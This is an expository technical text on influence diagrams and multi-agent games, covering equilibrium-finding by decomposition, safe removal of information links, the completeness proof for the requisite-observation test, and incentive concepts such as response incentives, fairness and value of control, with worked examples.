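The second taxi can choose its decision rule without knowing the first taxi's, so the taxi game splits into two easy problems. Koller and Milch used this idea to build a general method for finding a Nash equilibrium. With standard algorithms, solving time grows faster than the number of levels in the game tree, so solving several small games usually takes much less time than solving one large one.

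### Divide and conquer

The method first draws the relevance graph, which takes one run of Bayes-Ball per decision. It then sorts the decisions into strongly connected components. Two decisions belong to the same component if the arrows lead from each of them to the other, directly or through further decisions. A decision that lies on no cycle is a component by itself. Since no cycle can run through two components, one can always order them so that none relies on a later one. The algorithm follows that order:

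1. Give every decision a placeholder rule under which every option has a positive probability.
2. Take the next component and turn every decision outside it into a chance node that follows its current rule.
3. Find an equilibrium of the game that remains, in which only the component's own decisions are open.
4. Replace the component's placeholders with the equilibrium rules and return to step 2.

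When the algorithm reaches a component, all the outside rules that matter to that component are final. The other outside decisions still have placeholder rules, which can't affect which rules are best for the component. Each placeholder must give every option a positive probability, for the same reason that Single Policy Updating starts from uniform rules.

In the tree game, every component is a single decision. The algorithm starts with Doctor and compares calling the doctor with not calling, once for a sick tree and once for a healthy one. Doctor then becomes a chance node that follows Bob's best rule. Patio comes next and has four cases, because Alice knows whether she used poison and whether a doctor came. Poison is last and has one case, so the algorithm makes seven comparisons between two options in total. The strategic form of the same game is a table with an entry for each combination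 of complete plans. Bob has 4 plans and Alice has 2 × 2⁴ = 32, so the table has 128 entries.

Some games contain both single decisions and larger components. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2011) describes a game in which Alice and Bob choose at the same time, after which Alice sees both choices and chooses again. Her second decision relies on neither of the first two, so the algorithm solves it first and turns it into a chance node. The first two decisions rely on each other, so the algorithm has to solve them together. For such components, Koller and Milch convert what remains of the game into a tree and pass it to Gambit, a general program for solving games. The later software of Hammond and colleagues calls Gambit only when a component has more than one decision, and otherwise picks the best option in each case.

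### Where the proof needs memory

Step 3 ensures that no player can gain by changing rules within one component. In a Nash equilibrium, a player must also be unable to gain by changing rules in several components at once. Koller and Milch assume perfect recall to prove that this second condition holds.

A player who remembers everything never needs to know the rules behind their own earlier decisions. Suppose Alice is considering a new policy. At the last decision where it differs from her current one, her current rule is optimal and stays optimal whatever she changes earlier, so she loses nothing by going back to it. The same holds for each remaining difference, from last to first, until she is back at her current policy. The new policy therefore can't have been better.

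Without perfect recall, this argument can fail at the first step. In the limited-memory example with three fire crews, sending all three is best, even though sending any one alone is a mistake. Step 3 can also fail, because there may be no equilibrium to find if a player is forgetful, as when Bob has to confirm a choice of heads or tails that he no longer remembers.

The argument uses only the fact that Alice's decisions have an order in which none relies on an earlier one, not her memory itself. Milch and Koller call this weaker condition sufficient recall. A diagram has it if, for every player, the relevance graph restricted to that player's decisions contains no cycle. Different players' decisions may still rely on each other. With only one player, sufficient recall is the same as solubility. Milch and Koller report that every game with sufficient recall has an equilibrium in which players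 randomise separately at each decision, so step 3 always has an equilibrium to find.

### The Road experiment

Koller and Milch tested the algorithm on a game about a road that advances from north to south through undeveloped land. Each player owns a plot on one side of the road. When the road reaches the plot, its owner builds a factory, a shopping mall or houses. The owner's payoff depends on that choice, what the land is suitable for, and the buildings to the north, south and across the road. Each owner knows what their own land is suitable for and sees the nearest building to the north on each side of the road.

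Two owners who face each other can't see each other's choices, and each choice affects both payoffs, so their decisions rely on each other. Each also relies on the decision directly to the south, which comes later. Neither relies on any decision to the north, because the owners already see the nearest northern buildings and could learn nothing more from them except the suitability of northern land, which doesn't affect their payoffs. (In the card game, by contrast, a bet gives information about a card that affects both players.) The components are therefore pairs of facing plots, and the algorithm solves them from south to north.

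Even a short road is too much for a method that lists complete plans. With four plots and three possible values for each variable, the game tree has only 3⁸ = 6,561 leaves. But the two southern owners each see three variables, so each has 27 cases to cover and 3²⁷ possible plans, or about 7.6 trillion. The northern owners see only the suitability of their own land and have 3³ = 27 plans each. The strategic form therefore has

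(3²⁷)² × (3³)² = 3⁶⁰ ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁸

entries. Koller and Milch give the same formula but print 4.7 × 10²⁷, which is 3⁵⁸ and too small by a factor of nine.

When the algorithm solves a pair in the middle of the road, it uses a tree that branches only on the two buildings to the north, the suitability of the two plots and the two choices. This tree has 3⁶ = 729 leaves, regardless of the road's length. Koller and Milch found that the total time grew polynomially with the number of plots. They solved a game with 34 owners in about 1 hour and 21 minutes, though its full tree has 3⁶⁸ leaves (about 2.8 × 10³²).

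This is close to an ideal case for the method, because a longer road adds more components without making any of them larger.

### When splitting the game saves nothing

If all the decisions form one component, the algorithm has to solve the whole game at once. In an example from Blum and colleagues, landowners first plan and then build. Before building, most of them get an unreliable report of a neighbour's plan. Each landowner loses utility by departing from their own plan, but gains utility by building something different from one neighbour and the same as another. Every decision relies on every other, at least indirectly.

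Blum and colleagues therefore looked for savings inside a component. Their method changes the payoffs until the equilibrium is obvious, then gradually undoes the change while tracking how the equilibrium moves. It calculates expected payoffs with the kind of clique tables that Nilsson and Lauritzen used, without writing out the game tree. It solved the building game for nine landowners, whose tree has 2²⁶ outcomes, or about 67 million. Each step takes polynomial time if the tables stay small, but nobody has a bound on the number of steps, and the method sometimes cycled and had to restart. Blum and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether a MAID has more than one equilibrium, even if no node has more than five parents.

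*Putting MAIDs in Context* (Crowley, 2004) points out that splitting also saves little time in a game of perfect information. The relevance graph of such a game has no cycles, but one can already solve the game by working backwards through its tree.

When the available moves depend on earlier ones, the size of the diagram itself is a problem. In Crowley's example, two players take turns, and either can end the game on their turn. With six moves, the game tree has only seven leaves. The diagram cannot leave out moves after an early ending, so its table for the last payoff has 2⁶ = 64 rows, only two of which contain a nonzero payoff.

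The components may still be useful if the tables fit in memory. Crowley also describes a television contest in which players repeatedly vote someone off an island. The tables for this game are even larger than the game tree, but each round of voting is a separate component, so the algorithm can solve the rounds one at a time, starting with the last.

### Which observations players can ignore

Splitting a game doesn't reduce the number of cases each rule must cover. In a second version of the Road game, from a paper that Milch and Koller wrote in 2002 and published in 2008, owners see every building to the north. The components are still pairs, but an owner in row k now sees 2(k − 1) buildings and the suitability of their own land, so the rule must cover 3²ᵏ⁻¹ cases, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ in row 17.

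The requisite-observation test carries over to games, except that it counts only the payoffs of the player who makes the decision. As before, some best rule for that decision ignores a nonrequisite observation, whatever rules the players use at other decisions.

A game with several players has no single best policy for a reduction to preserve, so Milch and Koller call a reduction safe if every Nash equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original. Removing the wrong links can break this condition. Suppose the reduced game removes the link that lets Bob see whether his tree is sick. Never calling a tree doctor might then be his best policy and part of an equilibrium. In the original game, where he can see the tree, he may do better by calling one when it is sick.

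Milch and Koller prove that in any game with sufficient recall, it is safe to remove nonrequisite links one after another until none remain. But this procedure can stop too early. In their example, a film star and a robot fan each choose one of two restaurants. The robot wants to end up in the same restaurant as the star, and the star wants to avoid the robot. Both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign, but this affects neither player's payoff. The sign is requisite for each player because the other's choice might depend on it, so the procedure removes neither link. Yet removing both is safe, since neither player can gain from looking at a sign that the other ignores.

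### Starting with no links

To find such reductions, Milch and Koller work in the opposite direction. Their algorithm removes every information link and then goes through the decisions one at a time. At each decision, it temporarily restores all the missing links, keeps those that are now requisite, and removes the rest. It stops when a full round adds no links. In the restaurant example, it never keeps either link from the sign.

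In the second Road game, removing links one at a time achieves nothing. Facing owners see the same northern buildings, and each would like to predict the other's choice, so neither can ignore a building that the other might use. Starting with no links works much better. In the first round, the western owner in row two gets a link from the building directly to the north, but not from the one to the northeast, which so far affects nothing this owner cares about. The eastern owner in row two then gets links from both buildings. The northeast building now helps the western owner predict the eastern owner's choice, so the second round adds that link, and a third round adds none.

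The algorithm never links rows that aren't adjacent. It has to test the restored observations together, because a building two rows to the north would be useful to an owner who saw nothing else, but not to one who also sees the nearest row. After the first row, every rule covers 27 cases, as in the original Road game, even for an owner in row 17, whose rule would otherwise cover 5.6 × 10¹⁵.

An equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original game. To prove this, suppose that one player could gain in the original game by using some of the removed observations while the others kept their equilibrium rules. With sufficient recall, this player can find a best policy one decision at a time. At each decision, some best rule ignores the removed observations, because the algorithm would otherwise have restored them. The player could therefore gain at least as much in the reduced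 game, which contradicts the assumption that the players' rules were in equilibrium there.

Milch and Koller call the result the minimal safe reduction, but they prove the slightly narrower claim that it has the fewest links of any stable reduction. Here, a reduction is stable if every link it keeps is requisite and, for each decision, none of that decision's missing links would be requisite if all of them were restored. Removing links one after another finds the stable reduction with the most links. If the relevance graph has no cycles, the two reductions are the same, so the new algorithm has no advantage for a single decision-maker with sufficient recall. Neither method adds arrows to the relevance graph, so the components never become larger.

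The proof fails without sufficient recall. Suppose the star chooses a restaurant again a week later, having forgotten the first choice, and gets a small bonus for choosing the same one both times. The robot matters only on the first night. On both nights the star, but not the robot, knows which restaurant sponsored this year's winning youth baseball team. Knowing this on only one night is useless, so the algorithm restores neither link. In the reduced game's only equilibrium, the star picks at random each night and earns the bonus half the time. In the original game, the star can go to the sponsor's restaurant both nights, which is just as hard for the robot to predict and always earns the bonus. The reduced game's equilibrium is therefore not an equilibrium of the original. Sufficient recall rules out this game because the star's two decisions rely on each other.

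### Equilibria that disappear

A safe reduction can lose some of a game's equilibria, though it never adds false ones. For example, two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. If both choose A, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, these payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, both get 0. Before choosing, both see the result of a fair coin toss that doesn't affect the payoffs.

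| Equilibrium | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always choose A | 2 | 1 |
| Both always choose B | 1 | 2 |
| Each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both choose A on heads and B on tails | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The coin lets each player get their favourite equally often, on average. Without it, the only equilibrium that treats them equally is the third, in which they choose differently five times in nine. The graph is the same as in the restaurant sign example, so the minimal safe reduction removes both links from the coin. This keeps the first three equilibria but loses the fourth.

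The coin is useful to one player only if the other uses it. If the second player follows the coin, a first player who can't see it does best by always choosing A, which gives an average of 1 instead of 1.5. Removing links one at a time would keep both players' links to the coin, because each link is requisite while the other remains.

But that more cautious method can also lose a good equilibrium, as Milch and Koller show with another version of the restaurant story. The star now wants only the better food, but doesn't know which restaurant has it. The robot knows, and still wants only to be where the star is. The robot chooses first, and the star sees where it goes. In the best equilibrium, the robot goes to the restaurant with the better food and the star follows, so both get what they want.

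The test nevertheless classifies the robot's knowledge of the food as nonrequisite, because the robot's payoff depends only on where the two of them go. Once the link from the food to the robot's choice is removed, the star can no longer learn about the food from that choice, so the link from the robot's choice to the star's is removed too. If each restaurant is equally likely to have the better food, the star now gets it only half the time.

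The test correctly shows that the robot loses nothing by ignoring the food, as long as the star keeps following. It doesn't check whether the star would still have a reason to follow. Milch and Koller suggest that a better criterion would test whether any player would care if the robot ignored the food, but they leave its definition to future work.

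## Proof that the test for one decision cannot be improved (2019–2021)

With one agent and one decision, the agent can safely ignore every observation that the requisite-observation test rules out. Nielsen and Jensen tried to prove that no test based on the graph could rule out more, but their argument had a gap. Everitt and colleagues closed the gap for a single decision in a 2019 preprint and published a revised proof in *Agent Incentives* in 2021.

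The theorem covers any variable X that is not a descendant of the decision D, whether or not the decision-maker already observes it. Once the link X → D is added, if it was missing, the graph admits value of information for X if and only if X is requisite. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon had shown the "only if" half, the soundness of the test, in 1998. The "if" half is new and establishes completeness, meaning that every requisite X has positive value in at least one model on the graph.

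### Predicting the payoff without changing the choice

It is tempting to take this from the completeness of d-separation, which guarantees a model where the payoff depends on X. But the payoff can depend on X even when the best choice doesn't. Suppose that H and D are each 0 or 1, H is a fair coin toss that the decision-maker sees, and the payoff is U = H + D:

| | H = 0 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 0 | 1 |
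| D = 1 | 1 | 2 |

D = 1 is better by 1 in both columns, so someone who sees H chooses it either way and gets 1.5 on average. Someone who doesn't see H also chooses D = 1 and gets the same average. Seeing H therefore has no value, even though it makes the payoff exactly predictable, H and U are dependent, and the test classifies H as requisite.

For a single decision, the value of X can be written as

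Σ P(o) [ Σ P(x | o) max over d of E(U | d, o, x) − max over d of Σ P(x | o) E(U | d, o, x) ],

where o stands for the values of the other observations and U for the total payoff downstream of D. The outer sum runs over o and the inner sums over x. The bracket is zero exactly when some option is best for every x that can occur with o. To prove completeness, one therefore needs a model in which different values of X call for different choices.

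In the earlier example of the doctor whose faulty kits give random results, knowing whether the batch is faulty is informative but worthless only because exactly half the patients are ill. If 40% were ill, the doctor should treat nobody when the batch is faulty, and knowing whether it is faulty would be worth 0.02.

The H + D example is more robust, because D = 1 is still the better choice in both columns even if each of the four payoffs changes by less than 0.5. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that their test could count too many observations as valuable. They suggested that Meek's result, that almost all distributions on a graph have the dependences the graph allows, could probably be adapted to this problem. The H + D example shows that the result can't be carried over directly. If the four payoffs are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the two columns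 favour the same option half the time, and observing H then has no value.

### Two paths to the payoff

If X is requisite, the graph contains two paths that end at the same utility node U. The control path is a directed path from D to U. The information path connects X to U and is active given D and D's other observations.

The proof builds a model in which only these paths and a few branches from them carry information. All other variables are constant, and the variables on the paths do not depend on parents that are off the paths. The model is still consistent with the graph, as in Geiger and Pearl's proof for d-separation.

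The easier case is an information path without colliders. It either runs forward from X to U, or goes back from X to some variable V and then forward to U. The variable at the start of the forward part, X or V, is a fair coin toss, and the other variables on the path copy its result. The decision D is a choice of 0 or 1, which the variables on the control path copy. The payoff is 1 if the two bits that reach U match, and 0 otherwise.

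A decision-maker who sees X knows the bit and always matches it, so the expected utility is 1. Any other observation would block the information path if it were on it, so the others are all off the path and constant. They carry no information about the bit, so without X every rule has an expected utility of 0.5. In the doctor example, the information path is T ← H → U and the test is always right, so seeing the result raises the expected utility from 0.5 to 1.

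### One collider, worked in full

A collider on the information path has two neighbours on that path, so copying one of them is not enough. The proof instead sets the collider to the exclusive-or of both, written ⊕, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

The doctor's problem already has this form. Suppose that the doctor sees T and wants to know whether B would be worth seeing too. The information path is B → T ← H → U. A faulty batch reverses the result, so T = H ⊕ B. The only change the proof makes is that the batch is faulty half the time instead of one time in five. As before, the payoff is 1 if D = H. There are four equally likely cases:

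| H | B | T = H ⊕ B | T ⊕ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column always equals H, so a doctor who sees both T and B can always make the right decision by treating exactly when T ⊕ B = 1.

Now take away B. A positive result occurs in the second and third rows, and the patient is ill in only one of them, so

P(H = 1 | T = 1) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

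The same calculation for a negative result also gives 0.5. The expected utility is 0.5 whatever rule the doctor follows, so B is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

If the batch is faulty with some other probability b, a doctor with only T is right with probability b or 1 − b, whichever is larger. B is then worth the smaller of the two, which was 0.2 in the original example. Setting b to 0.5 makes T useless by itself, so the proof doesn't need a calculation of how much the doctor could learn from T alone.

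### More colliders

Suppose that the laboratory also checks the batch against a control sample. The check K correctly shows whether the batch is faulty unless the sample is spoiled (S), in which case it shows the opposite, so K = B ⊕ S. The doctor sees T and K and wonders whether it is worth finding out about the sample. The information path is now

S → K ← B → T ← H → U,

with colliders at K and T. Let S, B and H be independent fair coin tosses. A doctor who sees all three of S, K and T can calculate

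S ⊕ K ⊕ T = S ⊕ (B ⊕ S) ⊕ (H ⊕ B) = H,

because any bit that appears twice cancels out.

Without S, the doctor can't tell a case from the one in which S, B and H are all flipped, because flipping both inputs of an exclusive-or doesn't change its result. For example, T = 1 and K = 0 could mean that the patient is ill and the sample and batch are good, or that the patient is healthy, the sample is spoiled and the batch is faulty. These are equally likely, so the doctor is back to 0.5.

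The argument works for any number of colliders. Their values show which neighbouring bits differ, and X gives the one bit needed to work out the rest.

Both versions by Everitt et al. multiply values of −1 and 1, which has the same effect as an exclusive-or. The expected utility is then 1 with X and 0 without it. Carey et al. and van Merwijk et al. restate the construction with bits.

### When the paths cross

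In other graphs, the decision-maker may see only a descendant of a collider. The proof then picks a directed path from the collider to an observation and makes each variable along it copy the collider's value. For a doctor who sees the printed copy R but not T, this means the printer makes no mistakes, so R always matches T.

The control and information paths can also meet before they reach U. This happens, for example, when the treatment and the disease both affect recovery and the payoff depends only on recovery. The node where the paths meet computes whether the two bits match and passes the result on.

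When two colliders lead to the same observation, the 2019 proof lets that observation carry both values as a pair. The 2021 proof instead reroutes the information path through the point where the two branches meet, replacing the two colliders with a single one at that point. Each rerouting reduces the number of colliders, so the process ends.

A single model can also make every requisite observation valuable at once. One builds a separate model for each observation, gives every variable one component from each model, and adds up the payoffs. Losing any one observation then lowers the expected payoff by at least 0.5, because the components from the other models contain no information about the bit that observation was needed for.

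### Copying an expert who sees more

According to Everitt and colleagues, two other papers reached the result independently. One of them, *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022; first presented in 2020), is about imitation learning, in which a machine learns to act by copying an expert. Zhang and colleagues noticed that copying can fail when the expert sees something the learner doesn't.

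One example is a program that learns to drive from drone footage of a motorway. Human drivers react to the tail light of the car in front, but the drone records only the cars' positions and speeds. In a simplified version, the light and the traffic situation are independent fair coin tosses, and the right action is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The driver sees both and is always right. In the footage, the driver's action looks like a coin toss in either situation, so a program that copies it is right half the time. No other rule based on the footage does better, so the value of observing the tail light is 0.5.

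Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about a different question, whether the learner can match the expert's distribution of payoffs in every model on a graph. The learner can do this exactly when some set of its observations d-separates the action from the payoff in the graph without the arrows out of the action. To show that imitation can fail when no such set exists, they also use fair coins and exclusive-ors along an active path. In their model, the expert always gets the same payoff, and the learner gets it only half the time.

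An optimal decision-maker never does worse by seeing more, but a learner who copies an expert can. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a neighbouring car whose braking depends on the tail light and the weather, which also affects the expert driver's payoff. When a program copied the driver using only the speed of the car in front, its distribution of payoffs differed from the driver's by a total of 0.002. When the program also used the neighbour's braking, the difference was 0.29. The braking is a collider between the tail light and the weather, so conditioning on it opened a path from the driver's action to the payoff.

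Lee and Bareinboim gave the other independent proof in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*, also from 2020. They asked which variables an agent should set and which it should observe, and they also gave a criterion for problems with several decisions.

### What the theorem guarantees

The models in these proofs are very artificial. They use variables that behave like fair coins and evidence that is useless until one last piece makes it conclusive, and both are rare in practice. A doctor's test results, for example, are usually informative on their own and overlap with much of what a further test would reveal.

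Completeness requires only one model in which X has positive value, however strange that model is. The best attainable utility changes gradually as the probabilities and payoffs change, so X also has positive value in every model close enough to the constructed one. On the graph of the H + D example, seeing H is worth 0.5 if the payoff is for matching H, and nothing if the payoff is H + D. Small changes to the probabilities and payoffs don't change whether seeing H has value in either case, so we can't tell from the graph which to expect.

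The test "cannot be improved" only in the sense that no sound test based on the graph alone can rule out more observations. A test that ruled out a requisite observation would give the wrong answer in the constructed model. An analyst who knows more than the graph shows can often rule out more. In the H + D example, an analyst who knows that the payoff is a sum can replace U with two utility nodes, one that depends on H and one that depends on D. Only the second is downstream of the decision, so the test now rules out H.

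The theorem also does not determine how much an observation is worth. If one batch in a thousand were faulty, B would still be requisite for a doctor who sees T, but worth only 0.001.

In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied to more competitive departments. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues compared two imaginary universities that both take the applicant's choice of department into account. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students, while the other secretly wants to change the balance of men and women. Neither observes gender directly. In the first university's graph, the test shows that knowing an applicant's gender would be of no use, whatever numbers are attached to the graph. In the second university's graph, gender is requisite, so the university may be using the choice of department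 as a stand-in for gender, but the graph alone is not enough to tell whether it does.

Everitt and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that the theorem doesn't require the arrows to show causes. The value of an observation depends only on the distribution of payoffs under each policy, and reversing an arrow can leave that distribution unchanged. For example, if a doctor sees only T, then T is requisite and equally valuable whether the arrow is drawn H → T or T → H.

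## What an optimal decision responds to and what it seeks to control (2019 onwards)

Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people make better choices. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine-learning system will do once training has made it good at its objective. The system's output is the decision, its inputs are the observations, and the training objective is the utility. If every optimal policy has some unwanted feature, the designers have a reason to change the inputs or the objective before building the system. The theorems cover diagrams with one decision, which is enough to describe a system that makes predictions or one that picks a whole plan at the start of a task.

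Designers may worry that a system's output depends on something it shouldn't, such as an applicant's race, or that the system gains by changing something it should leave alone, such as its users' opinions. Both worries are about what would happen if some variable had a different value. Designers can't work this out from the value of information or from a diagram whose arrows show only dependence.

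### Models that compute each variable

A structural causal model computes each variable from its parents and a random disturbance:

V = f_V(parents of V, ε_V).

The disturbances are independent of one another, and together they determine every variable. In the doctor's model, H and B each equal their own disturbance. The test result is T = H ⊕ B, where ⊕ is again the exclusive-or, and the copy is R = T ⊕ E, where E is 1 when the printer garbles the result.

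An intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the disturbances unchanged. Y_x is the value that Y then takes. If the printer garbles one result in ten, seeing a positive copy raises the probability of disease from 0.5 to 0.74. Printing "positive" on every sheet is the intervention do(R = 1), and it leaves the probability of disease at 0.5. A soft intervention replaces the function for X with another function of the same parents and disturbance. Repairing the printer so that R = T is an example.

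In a causal influence diagram, the arrows into chance and utility nodes show causes in this sense. A full model on such a diagram has a function for every node except the decision, whose function is supplied by the policy. Everitt and colleagues trace this kind of model to the "functional influence diagrams" that the statistician Philip Dawid described in 2002.

### Why the arrows now have to show causes

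Reversing the arrow between H and T changes what the doctor responds to, but not the value of seeing T. Suppose the doctor sees only T and follows it. If the arrow is H → T, giving a healthy patient the disease would change the test result and therefore the treatment. If it were T → H, the disease would have no effect on the test or the treatment.

Questions about control also require causal arrows. Suppose a pharmacy always dispenses the drug that the doctor prescribes. Since the prescription and the drug never differ, a diagram with an arrow from the prescription straight to the payoff fits the data as well as one with an arrow from the drug to the payoff. Only the second diagram shows that swapping the drug would change the payoff.

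In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter (1995) had already found that ordinary influence diagrams are adequate for making decisions but not for working out what would have happened otherwise. In one of their examples, someone bets on the toss of a fair coin, and the diagram leaves out how the coin lands. Either bet has a 0.5 chance of winning, so the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to winning, even though on any particular toss the other bet would have had the opposite result.

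Their remedy was to use Howard's form of diagram, as Poh and Horvitz also did. It adds variables that describe how things would respond to each option. This makes the diagram causal downstream of the decision, but not upstream. Their earlier paper, *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), introduced the name "causal influence diagram" for a similarly limited kind of diagram. Everitt and colleagues need causal arrows throughout the diagram, because what a decision responds to lies upstream of it.

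*What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) compares the arrows in a purely probabilistic graph to construction lines on an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but don't represent anything in the house. To give the arrows causal meaning, Dawid adds a parent F to a variable, showing whether that variable was left alone or set from outside. Suppose T is a test result and H is a disease. The graphs T ← H and T → H are equivalent until F is added as a parent of T. In F → T ← H, the collider at T separates F from H, so setting the test result has no effect on the disease. In F → T → H, nothing blocks the path, so the graph allows an effect. A policy node is a similar device, attached to a decision.

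### Response incentives

A policy responds to X if, for some setting ε of the disturbances, an intervention on X would change the decision:

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).

A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy for a decision D responds to X. A diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction, the diagram with its nonrequisite information links removed, has a directed path from X to D.

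The criterion is sound because some optimal policy ignores all the nonrequisite observations. That policy's decision depends only on the links left in the minimal reduction. An intervention on X affects only what lies downstream of X. If no directed path leads from X to D in the minimal reduction, the intervention can't change this policy's decision, so not every optimal policy responds to X.

To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues adapt their earlier model, in which the decision-maker has to match a coin toss. They make X a switch that is normally on and lets the information through to a requisite observation. Turning it off erases the information, so the decision-maker no longer knows anything about the coin and cannot keep matching it. Every optimal policy therefore responds to the switch, even in the basic version of the model, where observing the switch would be worth nothing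 because it is always on unless someone intervenes.

For the doctor who sees both T and an exact copy R, the minimal reduction drops the link from R. An optimal rule that follows the copy would respond to a misprint, but R has no response incentive because another optimal rule follows the test instead. H and B both lead to D through T, and in this model both have a response incentive. If a good batch became faulty, the test result would change and so would the treatment. The doctor would be better off not responding to the batch, because responding to it is how patients get the wrong treatment. But with only these observations, the doctor cannot respond to the disease without also responding to the batch.

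A response incentive can also be desirable. Everitt and colleagues mention a shutdown button, which designers would want an AI system to respond to.

### Predicting students' grades

Everitt and colleagues' main fairness example is the earlier one of a university program that predicts applicants' grades from their high schools. The program also takes each applicant's gender as input, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. The diagram assumes that race affects which high school a student attends, but that gender does not affect a student's school, education or grade.

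Gender is nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction removes its link. The link from the high school stays, leaving the path race → high school → predicted grade, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. But race has no value of information, because it adds no information about the grade when the program already has the school as an input.

If the university removes high school from the program's inputs, no directed path leads from race to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears. Race now has value of information, because it is evidence about the school and therefore about the grade.

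| Variable | With the school: value of information | With the school: response incentive | Without the school: value of information | Without the school: response incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |

("Yes" means that the diagram admits the property.)

These two columns therefore answer different questions about fairness. Under a definition that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, a decision is counterfactually fair if changing a person's sensitive attribute, along with everything that depends on it, would leave the chance of each decision the same. For an attribute A with actual value a and another value a′, and observations o, this means

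P(D_a′ = d | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a) for every d.

Everitt and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute if and only if that attribute has no response incentive. Under a simpler graphical test from Kusner's group, a decision can be unfair only if a directed path leads to it from the attribute. That test flags both race and gender in the original diagram. The response-incentive test flags only race, because a program can predict as well as possible without using gender, although it could still use gender.

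Value of information is more useful as a warning about later changes. Suppose race affects where people live, and the university removes the high school and then adds the applicant's home address. The address is requisite because it is evidence of race, and therefore of the school. The path race → address → predicted grade restores the response incentive.

### When predictions widen a gap

A program's predictions can also be more unequal between groups than the outcomes it learns to predict. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, measure this by comparing the gap between the groups' average predictions with the gap between their average outcomes. If the first gap is larger, the program has introduced unfairness.

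In their hiring example, 80% of male applicants studied maths and 20% statistics, and the figures are reversed for women. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rate is 50.6% for men and 49.4% for women, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. A program that must predict "pass" or "fail" makes the fewest mistakes by predicting "pass" for every mathematician and "fail" for every statistician. It therefore predicts "pass" for 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 60 percentage points.

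"Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions: Graphical Conditions for Introduced Unfairness" proves that a diagram admits introduced unfairness exactly when some requisite input is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. For example, a diagram meets this condition if a person's degree is a requisite input and gender, the sensitive attribute, affects it.

The choice of penalty for errors also matters. With squared error, the best prediction is the expected outcome given the inputs, so the program predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and the gap stays at 1.2 points. For such penalties, unfairness can arise only if two further conditions hold: the attribute A is not already an input, and it would have value of information if it were. Otherwise, knowing A as well as the inputs o wouldn't change the expected outcome Y, so the average prediction for group a is

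E[E(Y | o) | a] = E[E(Y | o, a) | a] = E(Y | a),

which is the group's true average.

Their second example meets both conditions. A program uses an early music test to predict who will pass a final one. Half of each sex has high musical aptitude and a 95% chance of passing the final test, while the other half has a 5% chance. Men and women therefore pass it equally often. But all high-aptitude men pass the early test, compared with 90% of high-aptitude women and 5% of low-aptitude people of either sex. If the program minimizes squared error, its average predicted chance of passing the final test is about 0.52 for men and 0.48 for women.

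| Early test | Prediction without gender | Prediction for men, with gender | Prediction for women, with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Pass | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.903 |

Giving the program each person's gender lets it account for the test's bias, which removes the gap and makes both averages 0.5. (Ashurst and colleagues print 0.01 for men who fail, but their probabilities give 0.05.) Women who pass the early test get slightly lower predictions than before, which they might reasonably resent. The program is also still counterfactually unfair despite the equal averages, since a high-aptitude woman who failed the early test would have passed it as a man and received 0.907 instead of 0.14.

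These tests show only that unfairness is possible. For each test, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models that satisfied it. Of those that passed the general test, 20% had an introduced gap of more than 0.01 when the program had to predict a definite outcome. Of those that passed the stricter test, 16% had a gap that large when the penalty favoured the expected outcome. Unfairness can therefore be possible without being typical, but real hiring data aren't random, so these rates don't predict how often it occurs in practice.

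### Value of control

X has value of control if an agent could do better by choosing how X behaves as well as its own policy. Writing g for a new function of X's parents and disturbance, this means

max over π of EU(π) < max over π and g of EU(π, with X following g).

Shachter knew in 1986 that only variables upstream of a utility node could have value of control. Everitt and colleagues sharpen this to an exact test. A diagram admits value of control for a variable X other than the decision if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. To see that the test is sound, suppose X follows a new function g. An optimal policy for the changed model can still ignore the nonrequisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no path from X to a utility node, this policy has the same expected utility with or without g. The policy was also available before the change,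 so g cannot improve on the original model.

For the doctor who sees only T, ensuring that no batch is faulty would raise the expected utility from 0.8 to 1, so controlling B is worth 0.2. Controlling H is worth the same. A doctor who could decide who gets ill could make everyone healthy and treat no one, or make everyone ill and treat everyone. Both plans earn 1 because the payoff depends only on whether the treatment matches the disease. The value of control can reveal this kind of flaw in an objective even when the agent cannot exploit it.

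### Instrumental control incentives

The doctor's choice of treatment can't affect the batch or whether the patient was ill. To find what an agent might gain by influencing, one also has to consider what it is able to influence. Everitt and colleagues do this by letting the decision act on X separately from its other effects. U with subscript X_d is the payoff if X takes the value it would have under option d, while everything else follows the actual decision. X has an instrumental control incentive if there are observations o for which, under every optimal policy, some d gives

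E[U_(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

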